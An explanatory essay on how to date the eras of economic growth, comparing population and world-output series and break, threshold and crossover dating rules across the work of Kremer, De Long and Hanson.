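# Which quantity should date the eras of economic growth: population, output, income, energy or information?

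## What is a growth mode, and how is its start dated?

Economic historians commonly divide the human past into three eras by how most people made their living. For about two million years, humans and their ancestors hunted and foraged. Farming began in a few regions around 10,000 BC and slowly spread. Industry began to take over in the eighteenth century, starting in Britain. Population also grew faster in each era. Foraging populations took tens or hundreds of thousands of years to double, farming populations took centuries, and industrial ones have taken decades.

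A growth mode is a long period in which a chosen quantity grows at a roughly steady proportional rate, until a lasting shift to a much faster one. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Hanson (1998) fitted such modes to two million years of estimated world output. The idea assumes, as he acknowledged, that only a handful of the thousands of large changes in economic history were fundamental, and that the rest either made little difference or would have come at about the same time anyway. The main rival description is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy and never settles into a mode. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports this pattern for world output until the twentieth century.

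The definition speaks of "a chosen quantity", and there are at least five to choose from:

- Population counts the people alive, whatever they earn or know.
- Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year, corrected for inflation.
- Output per person divides that value, or a single country's GDP, by the number of people, and so measures average income.
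- Energy capture counts all the energy people take from the environment, as food, fuel, animal power, wind, water and electricity, either in total or per person.
- Information-processing capacity measures how much computation, storage or communication a society can perform, in human brains, institutions and machines.

The choice of quantity can determine whether an era exists at all. Newberry surveyed the long-run datasets in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and concluded that world population shows two important transitions, at the dawn of agriculture and the industrial revolution, while output per person shows only the industrial one.

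### Doubling times, and how three of the series fit together

A quantity that grows at a steady rate *g* doubles after a time *T* = ln 2 / *g*. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, a shortcut works for slow growth: divide 70 by the yearly percentage rate. Newberry gives 0.1 per cent a year as typical population growth for the farming era and 1 per cent as typical since the industrial revolution, which translate into doubling times of 700 and 70 years. (The shortcut fails when growth is fast. A quantity that grows by 100 per cent a year doubles in one year, where the shortcut gives 0.7.)

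Population, output and output per person are not independent of one another. Total output is the number of people multiplied by output per person. Take logarithms and the product becomes a sum; differentiate with respect to time, and the growth rate of output equals the growth rate of population plus the growth rate of output per person. Each growth rate is ln 2 divided by a doubling time, so ln 2 cancels and leaves

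1/T(output) = 1/T(people) + 1/T(income),

where "income" is short for output per person. Suppose the number of people doubles every 50 years and income every 35. Then 1/50 + 1/35 is about 0.0486, and output doubles every 21 years or so. In percentages, 1.4 plus 2.0 makes 3.4 per cent a year.

Output therefore doubles faster than either of its two components whenever both are growing. The identity also allows one series to grow at a steady rate while the growth rates of the other two change. If population growth slowed until population doubled only every 100 years, and income growth sped up until income doubled every 26, output would still double every 21 years. The output series would show no change of mode, while the population series would show a sharp slowdown and the income series an acceleration.

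The same arithmetic links total energy capture to energy capture per person.

### Why population can stand in for technology

Nobody recorded output for most of history, but estimates of population reach much further back. Researchers have therefore relied on population to date early changes in what people could do. The justification comes from the theory Thomas Malthus published in 1798, in which better technology eventually increases the population and leaves income per person near subsistence.

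The theory requires only that higher income raises population growth and that land is fixed, so that each additional worker adds less output than the one before. Ashraf and Galor (2011) model these conditions in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*. Output per worker is (*AX*/*L*)^α, where *A* is the level of technology, *X* the amount of land, *L* the number of workers and α a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much land matters in production. Parents spend a fixed fraction of their income on raising children, so the number of surviving children rises in proportion to income. Population stops changing when each adult has one surviving child (the model gives every child a single parent). This happens only when income equals the cost of raising a child divided by the fraction of income that parents spend on children. Technology does not appear in that expression, so inventions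 cannot change the long-run level of income.

If technology doubles and α is one third, income per worker rises by 26 per cent. Families then grow, more workers share the same land, and income falls until the population has doubled and income is back where it began.

While this regime holds, income has no lasting growth, so 1/T(income) is zero and the identity above reduces to T(output) = T(people). Population and output then give the same dates, and both follow technology.

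Population figures are a better guide to when technological progress changed pace than to how fast it was. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) uses a similar model, but technology multiplies the whole of output rather than only the effectiveness of land. A 1 per cent improvement in technology then supports about 3 per cent more people if land's share of output is one third, which Kremer considered a generous figure. In both versions, population growth changes at the same time as the pace of invention, but population and technology may have different doubling times.

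Ashraf and Galor also tested the theory by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500 CE. They used how early a region took up farming as a proxy for technology. Dense populations may themselves produce more inventions, so to separate cause from effect they traced the differences in timing back to the number of domesticable wild plants and animals native to each region in prehistory. Better technology and more productive land went with significantly denser populations. Their estimated effects on income per person were about a tenth the size of those on density, and not distinguishable from zero. The finding on density deserves more weight than the finding on income, because income estimates for these centuries rest on little evidence. One long-run series that Newberry reviewed assumes near-subsistence income before 1500.

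Population is a slow proxy for productivity even where the Malthusian theory holds. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses wages and population to estimate productivity in England from 1250 to 1870, and finds no productivity growth until 1600. Between 1300 and 1450, recurrent plague halved the population and real wages rose substantially. Population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. So population collapsed and slowly recovered during three centuries in which, by these estimates, technology did not improve. The recovery took so long because population responded weakly to income. A doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and half the effect of a plague remained more than a century later.

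A lag of a century or two between output and population hardly matters for dating an era that lasted ten thousand years, but it matters a good deal for dating the start of industry. Soon afterwards, population no longer works as a proxy for output at all. Ashraf and Galor report that income per person has risen about tenfold in the past two centuries, so output has grown much faster than population.

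### Break, threshold and crossover

Dating the start of a growth mode requires a dating rule as well as a series. A dating rule is a test that locates a boundary in the series, and the literature uses three kinds.

A break rule looks for a lasting change in the growth rate. The standard statistical version, which the econometricians Bai and Perron developed, searches all possible sets of break dates for the set that best fits the data, then tests whether each additional break improves the fit by more than chance would. A less formal break rule gives two dates for England, 1600 and 1810. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity growth rose from zero to about 2 per cent per decade in 1600, and to about 5 per cent per decade from 1810.

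A threshold rule fixes a number in advance and takes the date at which the series, or its growth rate, passes it. On the English figures, a threshold of 0.3 per cent a year would skip 1600 and date the start of growth to about 1810. The best-known example in research on modern economies comes from Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, who in 2005 counted a growth acceleration when growth of income per person rose by at least 2 percentage points, stayed up for at least eight years and reached at least 3.5 per cent a year. Only the last of these conditions is a pure threshold; the others describe a break of a minimum size and length. Such rules are easy to apply, but the choice of numbers is hard to defend. SUERF's *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations* describes another drawback, which is that rules based on averages can count a period with a few boom years among bad ones.

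Different rules for identifying a break can give very different results on the same data. *Looking for a Break*, by Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, compares two rules using GDP per person in 125 countries from 1950 to 2010. The Bai–Perron statistical test found 125 breaks. A combined rule, which used the test's method to propose candidate dates but accepted or rejected each one by the size of the change in growth, found 314. Earlier studies based on the test had given China a single break, in 1977 or 1978; the combined rule gave it four, in 1960, 1968, 1977 and 1991. The difference comes largely from noise. The statistical test misses big changes in volatile series but picks up small ones in smooth series, such as a shift of about one percentage point in Canada in 1979 that the combined rule rejected. Estimates for the distant past are noisier than anything in that dataset, so this weakness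 is a concern for break tests on ancient populations.

The crossover rule instead treats the series as the sum of an old, slow-growing part and a new, fast-growing part, and picks the date at which the new part becomes the larger. Hanson uses this rule to date his modes, and he has a good reason for thinking in terms of two parts. Many activities grow much faster than the economy around them, but nearly all of them slow down as they run into the limits of that economy. Very rarely, one keeps its pace until it has transformed the whole economy. Under the crossover rule, the many activities that slow down early don't count as new modes, because they never become the larger part. However, the two parts can't be observed directly and must be estimated by fitting a model. On the same data, two ways of combining them put the crossover to industry at 1903 and at 2020.

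### One series, four dates

An artificial example avoids noise and doubts about modelling. Suppose an economy has an old part that doubles every 900 years and a new part that doubles every 15 years, and the new part starts at 0.1 per cent of the total. The old part always grows by 0.077 per cent a year and the new part by about 4.6 per cent. The growth rate of the total is the average of these two rates, weighted by each part's share, so it rises only because the new part's share grows.

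| Rule | Years after the start | New part's share | Growth of the total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break: growth is twice the old part's rate | 63 | 1.7% | 0.15% |
| Threshold: growth passes 1% | 122 | 20% | 1% |
| Crossover: new part exceeds old | 152 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Threshold: growth passes 3.5% | 177 | 75% | 3.5% |

The dates span more than a century, and thresholds can fall on either side of the crossover depending on the number someone picked.

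The early date in the first row would also be almost impossible to detect in practice, because the total grows by only 7 per cent over those 63 years. The world figure for 1700 in HYDE, the population database that Newberry prefers, has an uncertainty of 25 per cent. With a long record on both sides, a statistician could instead fit two straight trend lines to the logarithm of the series and find the best place to join them. If the record is equally long on either side of year 152, the best join is at year 152, because that is where the trends of the two parts meet. "Break" can thus mean either the first departure from the old trend or the best-fitting join, and here the two are about 90 years apart.

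The length of that gap depends mostly on the new part's doubling time. In the example, it takes about six doublings to get from the first row of the table to the crossover. If the old part instead doubles every 230,000 years and the new one every 900, roughly as in Hanson's model for foraging and farming, the gap grows to eight doublings, or about 7,200 years. Two scholars could accept every figure in the same series and still disagree by that much about when the farming era began, so a date for an era is hard to interpret unless its author names both the series and the rule.

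## When do the eras begin if we count people?

Population is the oldest of the five series, because governments counted people for taxes and armies long before anyone tried to measure an economy. It is also the most used, and Hanson (2000) notes that most attempts to model long-run history formally have relied on it.

World totals for the past two thousand years rest mainly on written records such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Totals for dates before about 200 BC are inferences from archaeology and anthropology. Many of the figures in circulation come from two compilations. Edward Deevey's, published in 1960, goes back a million years. The *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, adds up other authors' regional estimates from 10,000 BC onwards. The HYDE database covers the same span as the *Atlas*. Geneticists separately infer past numbers from the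 diversity of DNA in people alive today. Hanson replaced Deevey's figures for the deep past with newer genetic estimates from Hawks and colleagues (2000).

The compilations agree closely for recent centuries but poorly for earlier ones. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* (Stutz, 2014) compares the main ones. Their estimates range from 1,625 to 1,668 million people for 1900, from 425 to 500 million for 1500, and from 170 to 300 million for the year 1. For 4000 BC, McEvedy and Jones estimate 7 million and Deevey estimates 86.5 million. Even these differences understate the uncertainty, because some compilers copied from others.

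Errors in these figures also affect other series, since DeLong (1998) based his estimates of world output on population totals from Kremer, who took most of them from McEvedy and Jones.

### Kremer's million years

The best-known analysis of the whole series is Kremer's. His model adds one assumption to the Malthusian theory described above: each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a population twice as large produces twice as many useful ideas and everyone can benefit from all of them. Technology *A* therefore grows at a rate proportional to population *P*:

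growth rate of *A* = *gP*,

where *g* is inventiveness per person. In the Malthusian regime population grows 1/α times as fast as technology, where α is land's share of output, which gives

growth rate of *P* = (*g*/α) *P*.

Growth under this equation is hyperbolic. Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings take a finite time.

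Kremer tested the prediction on 37 intervals between one million BC and 1990, using Deevey's figures before 10,000 BC, McEvedy and Jones's after that, and mostly United Nations data from 1920. Population growth was about half a percentage point a year faster for each additional billion people. The result barely changed when he dropped everything before 200 BC, and it was similar with the rival datasets of Deevey, Clark and Durand. Kremer also pointed out that random measurement error would make the relationship look weaker. An undercount in one year makes the population look too small and its subsequent growth too fast, which is the opposite of the predicted pattern.

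If Kremer is right that growth sped up all along, the search for boundaries is partly misguided, and the industrial revolution was just the period when the acceleration became obvious. He tested for a break at 1800 and found none in the full sample, but one did appear when he ended the sample in 1960, before population growth levelled off.

His second test used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced further, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was close to Australia's, though its land was probably better, and it lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and fire-making. The people of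 Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this exact ranking would be 1 in 120.

The ranking is suggestive, but it covers only five places. Larger regions also have more species worth domesticating, which Ashraf and Galor found to matter a great deal for early farming, so we can't conclude from the ranking that the number of inventors was the cause. The magnitudes fit less well than the ranking. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer needed population to affect growth about six times as strongly as in his regression, and even then the model predicted less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density.

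### Did farming speed up population growth?

In the figures Kremer used, the boundary between foraging and farming comes surprisingly late, around 5000 BC. Population grew by about 0.003 per cent a year from 25,000 to 10,000 BC and by 0.0045 per cent over the next five thousand years, while farming was getting started. Growth then jumped to 0.03 per cent, and rose to 0.07 per cent from 4000 BC. In Deevey's figures, growth surged to 0.07 per cent a year from 8000 to 4000 BC, then dropped to 0.01 per cent for four thousand years. Applying the same break rule to both sets of figures would give dates three thousand years apart.

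Archaeologists have since tried to measure early growth more directly, by counting radiocarbon dates. More people light more fires and leave more charcoal, so the number of dated samples from each century, after corrections, should rise and fall with the population. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015) compares early European farmers with foragers who lived in North America at the same time, and finds that the two groups grew at the same rate. The foragers lived in what are now Wyoming and Colorado. *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (Bettinger, 2016) dates the record of their growth to between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. Their numbers rose by 0.041 per cent a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Zahid and colleagues report a long-term rate of 0.04 per cent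 for populations worldwide during most of the Holocene, the warm period that began about 12,000 years ago. They suggest that climate or human biology determined the growth rate, regardless of how people got their food.

On this basis, Kelly suggests in Wyoming Public Media's *UW Archeologists Co-Author Study Challenging Common Knowledge On Population Growth* that the only big change in human demographic history may have come in the nineteenth century.

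Simple arithmetic rules out the strongest version of that claim. McEvedy and Jones estimate that 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BC. If the population had always grown at 0.04 per cent a year, it would have been a single couple about 36,000 years earlier, and humans are far older than that. Average growth before the Holocene must therefore have been much slower, either because populations crept upwards or because they grew and repeatedly crashed. Growth of 0.04 per cent a year after 10,000 BC would give about 220 million people by the year 1, which is well within the range of the historical estimates. So the radiocarbon result is compatible with a real boundary in the population series somewhere near the end of the Ice Age, but it casts doubt on the label, because foragers seem to have crossed that boundary too.

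Other evidence links faster growth to farming itself. Populations with many births leave a high proportion of young skeletons in their cemeteries. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, found that this proportion rose in Europe after farming arrived, from about 9,000 years ago, and that the region's radiocarbon record also shows faster growth. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* dates a considerable shift in growth to about a century after the first signs of rice farming.

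These findings don't necessarily contradict Zahid and colleagues. The Kyushu study covers a short period, and its growth rates are too high to compare directly with averages over millennia. When farming reaches a region, the land can feed more people, and the population grows quickly until it reaches the new limit. Growth may then fall back to its old long-run rate. On this reading, farming raised the level of population one region at a time, and the world total grew faster only while farming was spreading. That would not make farming a growth mode, which requires a lasting change in the growth rate.

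The genetic evidence supports farming as the cause more strongly. Gignoux, Henn and Mountain (2011) used complete mitochondrial genomes, the small part of human DNA that people inherit only from their mothers. They separated the lineages associated with farmers from those associated with foragers and estimated the size of each group through time. Distinct expansions appeared in Europe, south-east Asia and sub-Saharan Africa within the last 10,000 years, close to the archaeological dates for farming in each region, and growth was about five times as fast as in earlier expansions of foragers. Hawks discusses this work in *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions* and sees two phases of expansion in Africa, one before 30,000 years ago and another with farming.

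Other genetic studies date the main population expansions to before farming. Some mitochondrial analyses put those in Africa and Europe between about 15,000 and 11,000 years ago, and several Y-chromosome studies put them earlier still.

The method is also a problem, because DNA diversity reveals the effective population size rather than the headcount. This is roughly the size of an idealised population with the same diversity. For humans it is around 10,000, far below any plausible headcount, and it can fall while the number of people rises. If a tribe with better farming wipes out its neighbours and fills their land, the headcount goes up but the neighbours' genetic diversity disappears. Ancient DNA suggests that such replacements happened often. The genetic results are therefore better evidence that farmers' lineages expanded than that total population grew five times as fast.

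### How much can the early figures bear?

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the most thorough critique of the old data. He disputes the claim that growth was hyperbolic from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC, he reports, ultimately derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He doesn't think the data for later centuries are much more reliable. He recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent. Garfinkel agrees that growth accelerated in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend.

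The estimates in Stutz's table show that a small error can change the result. If we assume there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, we can compare growth before and after the year 1 using three sources: McEvedy and Jones, the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben, and the United Nations.

| Source | Population in year 1 | Population in 1500 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Growth per year, year 1 to 1500 |
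|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 million | 425 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| Biraben | 252 million | 461 million | 0.041% | 0.040% |
| United Nations | 300 million | 500 million | 0.043% | 0.034% |

During the farming era, growth speeds up in the first row, stays level in the second and slows in the third. The doubling time after the year 1 ranges from about 1,100 to 2,000 years. Kremer's case for continuous acceleration before 1500 relies on the first row, and so does any claim that the farming era had a particular steady rate.

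In the discussion below Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano largely accepted this point. He had argued that if population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would imply 13,000-fold growth, far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But he noted that if population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the implied earlier growth is 100-fold, which is quite plausible. He still did not think losing these data should change anyone's mind about hyperbolic growth, because it removes one piece of evidence and returns people to whatever they thought before. Christiano considered a smooth but noisy acceleration the simpler starting assumption, since a model with three separate eras needs more parameters and still fits the gradual rise after 1500 badly.

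Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look gradual, and that the years after 1500 are a poor test because maize and potatoes from the Americas raised food production in the Old World. He also gave some weight to the view of most economic historians that the industrial revolution changed how growth worked.

David Roodman, who has built a statistical model of long-run growth, complained that hardly anyone apart from Kremer had given an explicit account of how noise behaves. Comparing models requires one, because any curve fits the data if the discrepancies are treated as noise. His complaint applies to both sides, and he was himself open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. A later essay, *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

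Garfinkel seems right about the farming era. Population grew at least ten times faster in the last ten thousand years than in the Ice Age, a gap too large for any plausible error in the estimates to explain. The era's start date is uncertain by several millennia, and we don't know whether growth changed pace between then and 1500.

### The modern rise and the peak of the 1960s

Population figures are good enough for dating the eras only in the last few centuries. The rates below come from Kremer's table up to 1990 and, after that, from the United Nations counts that Stutz reproduces.

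| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 0.25% | 280 |
| 1600–1650 | 0% | none |
| 1650–1700 | 0.23% | 310 |
| 1700–1750 | 0.33% | 210 |
| 1750–1800 | 0.45% | 155 |
| 1800–1850 | 0.58% | 120 |
| 1850–1875 | 0.40% | 175 |
| 1875–1900 | 0.82% | 85 |
| 1930–1940 | 1.1% | 64 |
| 1950–1960 | 1.8% | 38 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.0% | 34 |
| 1980–1990 | 1.8% | 38 |
| 1999–2012 | 1.2% | 58 |

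Population growth in the late seventeenth century was no faster than in the sixteenth, and was partly a recovery from the Thirty Years' War and the collapse of the Ming dynasty. Growth first exceeded that of every earlier period in the table in the first half of the eighteenth century, so a break rule puts the start of the modern era at about 1700. A threshold of 0.5 per cent a year puts it at 1800, and a threshold of 1 per cent puts it in the 1930s.

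New crops and newly cleared land probably explain more of the early rise in population after 1700 than machines do. World population rose by 290 million between 1700 and 1800, and China, which did not industrialise, accounts for 170 million of the increase. China also grew faster than Europe in both halves of the century. Dating the eras by population therefore starts the modern era before the factories.

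Stutz doubts that the eighteenth century needs a special explanation. He uses a model by the demographer Joel Cohen in which population growth can raise the number of people the land supports by making societies larger and better organised. Run from the year 1 with fixed rules, the model produces a long period of very little growth, then a surge over the last two centuries. Stutz concludes that the modern explosion had pre-industrial roots. The result shows that population growth can accelerate sharply without an outside shock, but a model tuned to fit the known totals can't show that this is what happened.

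The United Nations counts place the peak in the growth rate more precisely, in 1965–1970, when population grew by about 2.1 per cent a year, fast enough to double in 34 years. Growth has slowed ever since. The United Nations' 2024 projections put world population at about 8.2 billion, growing by slightly less than 0.9 per cent a year. That is close to the rate of the 1920s and would double the population in about 80 years. Population is projected to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly.

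### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

Just before the peak, in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the best-known curve fitted to this series in a *Science* article titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population since the time of Jesus and extended it to the date at which population became infinite. They evidently chose a Friday the thirteenth as a joke, as the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy remarks in its study of long-run growth.

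The formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until the date. (The fitted exponent on the years left is 0.99.) Actual population stayed close to the curve, and slightly above it, until the early 1990s, even though its growth rate had been falling since about 1970. After that the gap grew quickly. The curve gives 12 billion people for 2012, when there were about 7 billion, and about 200 billion for the start of 2026.

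A hyperbola of this kind was bound to fail eventually. Its growth rate is roughly one divided by the number of years left before it reaches infinity, which implies growth of 2 per cent a year in 1977 and 10 per cent by 2017. Stutz puts the biological maximum for humans somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent, but population fell below the curve well before biology could have stopped it. Kremer's explanation is that population takes time to respond to better technology. As technology speeds up, income per person starts to rise faster than population growth can bring it back down, and once people are rich enough they choose to have fewer children. He therefore argued that the slowdown differed in kind from earlier dips, which came from war and disease, although his preferred statistical test found little evidence of a break at 1970. His data ended in 1990, and the slowdown has now lasted more than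 half a century.

This makes population an awkward way to date the industrial era. World population grew at a roughly steady modern rate only from about 1950 to 1990, long enough to double once. By comparison, it doubled six or seven times between 10,000 BC and 1500. After about 1990 growth slowed, and no faster mode took over.

Population growth peaked in the late 1960s, and its decline since then reflects decisions about family size. Measured by population alone, the industrial era is now coming to an end. In the Malthusian regime, slower population growth would have been a sign of slower invention. That inference stopped working once richer parents began to have fewer children, so the decline since 1970 is not evidence of a slowdown in technology or production.

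## When do the eras begin if we count world output?

World output should be a better guide to the modern period than population, because it keeps rising as people become able to do more, even after they choose smaller families. Hanson preferred it for this reason. But economists have direct estimates of world output only for the last two centuries, so the earlier figures are reconstructions.

### How De Long extended the series back a million years

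The economic historian J. Bradford De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, multiplied the world's population at each date by an estimate of average income. He took the population figures from Kremer. For income from 1820 onwards, he used figures from Angus Maddison, who had compiled national accounts for as many countries as he could.

De Long had no income data for the years before 1820, so he inferred income from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. Each additional percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 prices. De Long treated this relationship as Malthusian and applied it to earlier periods, inferring low income from slow population growth and higher income from faster growth, without using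 data on wages or harvests. For example, Kremer's population total stays at 360 million from 1200 to 1300, and De Long's income estimate falls from $386 to $331 over the same century.

Before about 1800, the output series is therefore essentially a rescaled population series. From 10,000 BC to 1500, De Long's world output grows about 159-fold, with population growing 106-fold and income per person 1.5-fold. Even that 1.5 is derived from population growth. He also published a version that holds income per person constant until 1500, so output in that period is population multiplied by a fixed number.

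In Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, De Long acknowledged that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air" by inference from slow population growth. Heights gave him some independent evidence of low incomes. Adult men in preindustrial societies were about 63 inches tall, against 69 today, with no consistent trend between the invention of farming and the start of industry. But income that stayed roughly constant for ten thousand years doesn't help to date anything within that period.

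Agreement between population and output about the start of farming is therefore not independent confirmation, because both are based on the same figures. The method also exaggerates changes in the pace of growth. When population growth speeds up, estimated output rises both because there are more people and because the formula assigns each person a higher income.

Other output series have the same problem. Newberry found only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, De Long's and Maddison's, and Maddison's estimates before 1500 draw heavily on the same *Atlas* by McEvedy and Jones. The series now in common use, Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, takes World Bank figures from 1990 and extends them backwards with the growth rates in Maddison's database.

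### An adjustment that begins in 1800

De Long also adjusted his estimates for new kinds of goods, which matters a great deal for dating the industrial era. Maddison valued past production at recent prices, which ignores that many goods did not exist in the past. De Long remarked that he would be very unhappy to keep his income but be able to spend it only on goods that were made before 1800. In some growth models, the right measure of output is purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods available. He estimated that three-quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods invented since 1800, which suggests a fourfold increase in variety. He therefore multiplied the growth of income since 1800 by four, a step he called somewhat arbitrary.

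He spreads this factor of four evenly over two centuries, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800 and nothing before. He published the series with and without the factor. The growth rates below follow from his tables.

| Period | Population, per year | Output without new goods | Output with new goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1700 | 0.18% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.33% | 0.51% | 0.51% |
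| 1750–1800 | 0.45% | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| 1800–1850 | 0.58% | 0.75% | 1.45% |
| 1850–1875 | 0.40% | 1.14% | 1.84% |
| 1875–1900 | 0.82% | 1.98% | 2.69% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.88% | 1.95% | 2.65% |
| 1950–1970 | 1.94% | 4.87% | 5.60% |
| 1970–2000 | 1.78% | 3.43% | 4.14% |

With De Long's adjustment for new goods, growth more than doubles in 1800 and passes 1 per cent a year at once. Without it, growth barely changes in 1800 and first exceeds 1 per cent a year after 1850. The break at 1800 in the adjusted series is thus largely De Long's own assumption. New goods surely did make people better off, and some allowance for them is better than none, but they did not start arriving in 1800.

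AI Impacts worked from the unadjusted series. Hanson used the adjusted one, which De Long preferred, and his results inherit the jump.

### Four exponentials added together

Hanson measured output in an unusual unit, the number of people it could support at subsistence, which makes the link with population explicit. Only two of the 54 data points in his series come before 10,000 BC. They are estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. By contrast, 18 of the dates in De Long's table fall between 1850 and 2000.

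He first modelled the series as a sum of exponentials, in which each part grows at its own constant rate and doesn't affect the others. He chose the starting sizes and growth rates that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output. A sum of three parts fitted visibly badly, but a sum of four fitted well, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 860-year part became the largest in 4700 BC, the 58-year part in 1730 and the 15-year part in 1903.

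Simple arithmetic is enough to reproduce the first doubling time. Growing from ten thousand people to the 4 million of 10,000 BC takes 8.6 doublings, which over 1.99 million years is one about every 230,000 years. If the population started at a hundred thousand instead, the doubling time would be about 370,000 years. Hanson later described the data for the forager and early farming eras as pretty poor in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias.

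The farming date also comes directly from the population figures. Growth in Kremer's totals jumps at about 5000 BC, so any curve fitted to them will turn then. De Long notes that Blaxter put the population around 5000 BC about eight times higher than anyone else did. On that figure, most of the early acceleration would have come before 5000 BC, and the crossover would presumably move earlier too.

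Hanson interpreted three of his four parts as hunting, farming and industry, but he had no natural interpretation for the 58-year part. It seemed to be there only because growth rose more gradually between farming and industry than a sum of two exponentials allows. So 1730 may be the start of an extra growth mode, or merely a result of adding a term to make the model fit.

### A formula that lets transitions be slow or sudden

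To do without the patch, Hanson replaced the sum with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace one another. It has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES for short. If *x* is the old part of the economy and *y* the new part, total output is

C(*x*, *y*, *a*) = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*).

When the power *a* is 1, the total is the ordinary sum *x* + *y*. As *a* becomes very large, the total approaches the larger of *x* and *y*, and the economy switches abruptly from one growth rate to the other. When *a* is close to zero, the switch takes a very long time.

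Differentiating the formula shows why. The growth rate of the total is a weighted average,

growth of C = (1 − *w*) × growth of *x* + *w* × growth of *y*,

where the weight *w* on the new part satisfies *w*/(1 − *w*) = (*y*/*x*)^*a*. Both parts grow at constant rates, so *y*/*x* rises exponentially. The power *a* determines how strongly the weight responds to that rise. If *a* is 0.1, the new part must gain ten times as many doublings on the old one as under a plain sum before it has the same influence on growth. Taking *w* from 10 to 90 per cent requires

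ln 81 / (*a* × difference between the two growth rates)

years.

Hanson combined three modes by using the formula twice, with a separate power for each transition. The table compares the two fits, as he gave them in May 2000.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Largest from, sum | Doubling time, CES | Largest from, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
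| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The abstract of Hanson's December 2000 revision gives round numbers for the same two models. There, each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the last and raised output by a factor of a few hundred, which agrees with the May figures for the CES model.

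The power was 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. By the expression above, the growth rate took about 2,400 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way to the farming rate, and takes about 430 years to cover the same share of the industrial transition. Hanson interpreted the difference in economic terms. Farming replaced hunting because farmers competed with hunters for land and labour. Industry and farming complemented each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and farms adopted industrial technology.

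Both models have eight adjustable numbers. Hanson preferred the CES version, though its squared error is 8.5 per cent smaller, which is hardly decisive. On his measure, both models have average errors below 2 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, though the hyperbola has far fewer numbers to adjust. The hyperbola also reaches infinity in 2004.

### Why the same data give 1730, 1903 and 2020

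The CES date is the strangest of the three. A March 2000 draft put it at 2019, which Hal Finney (2000) first took for a misprint. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he asked whether agriculture really produced more than industry, as the date seemed to imply if the farming part was still the larger. Hanson accepted in the paper that one can't take the labels so literally, and that much of today's non-farming economy would have to belong to the "old" mode.

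The formula gives a better answer to Finney's question. When the two parts are equal, each is half of the total under a plain sum, but under the CES formula with a power of 0.094, the total is 2^(1/0.094), or about 1,600, times as large as either. These aren't parts in the accounting sense, and no statistician could measure whether the new one had overtaken the old. In the model, 2020 is only the year when growth is halfway between the farming rate and the final industrial rate.

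The three dates therefore answer different questions:

- In 1730, the 58-year part outgrew farming, so this is when the economy stopped being mainly a farming-rate economy.
- In 1903, the 15-year part outgrew the 58-year part, which makes it the date when the economy began to grow mainly at its recent speed.
- In 2020, growth was due to reach half of a final rate that the world has never experienced.

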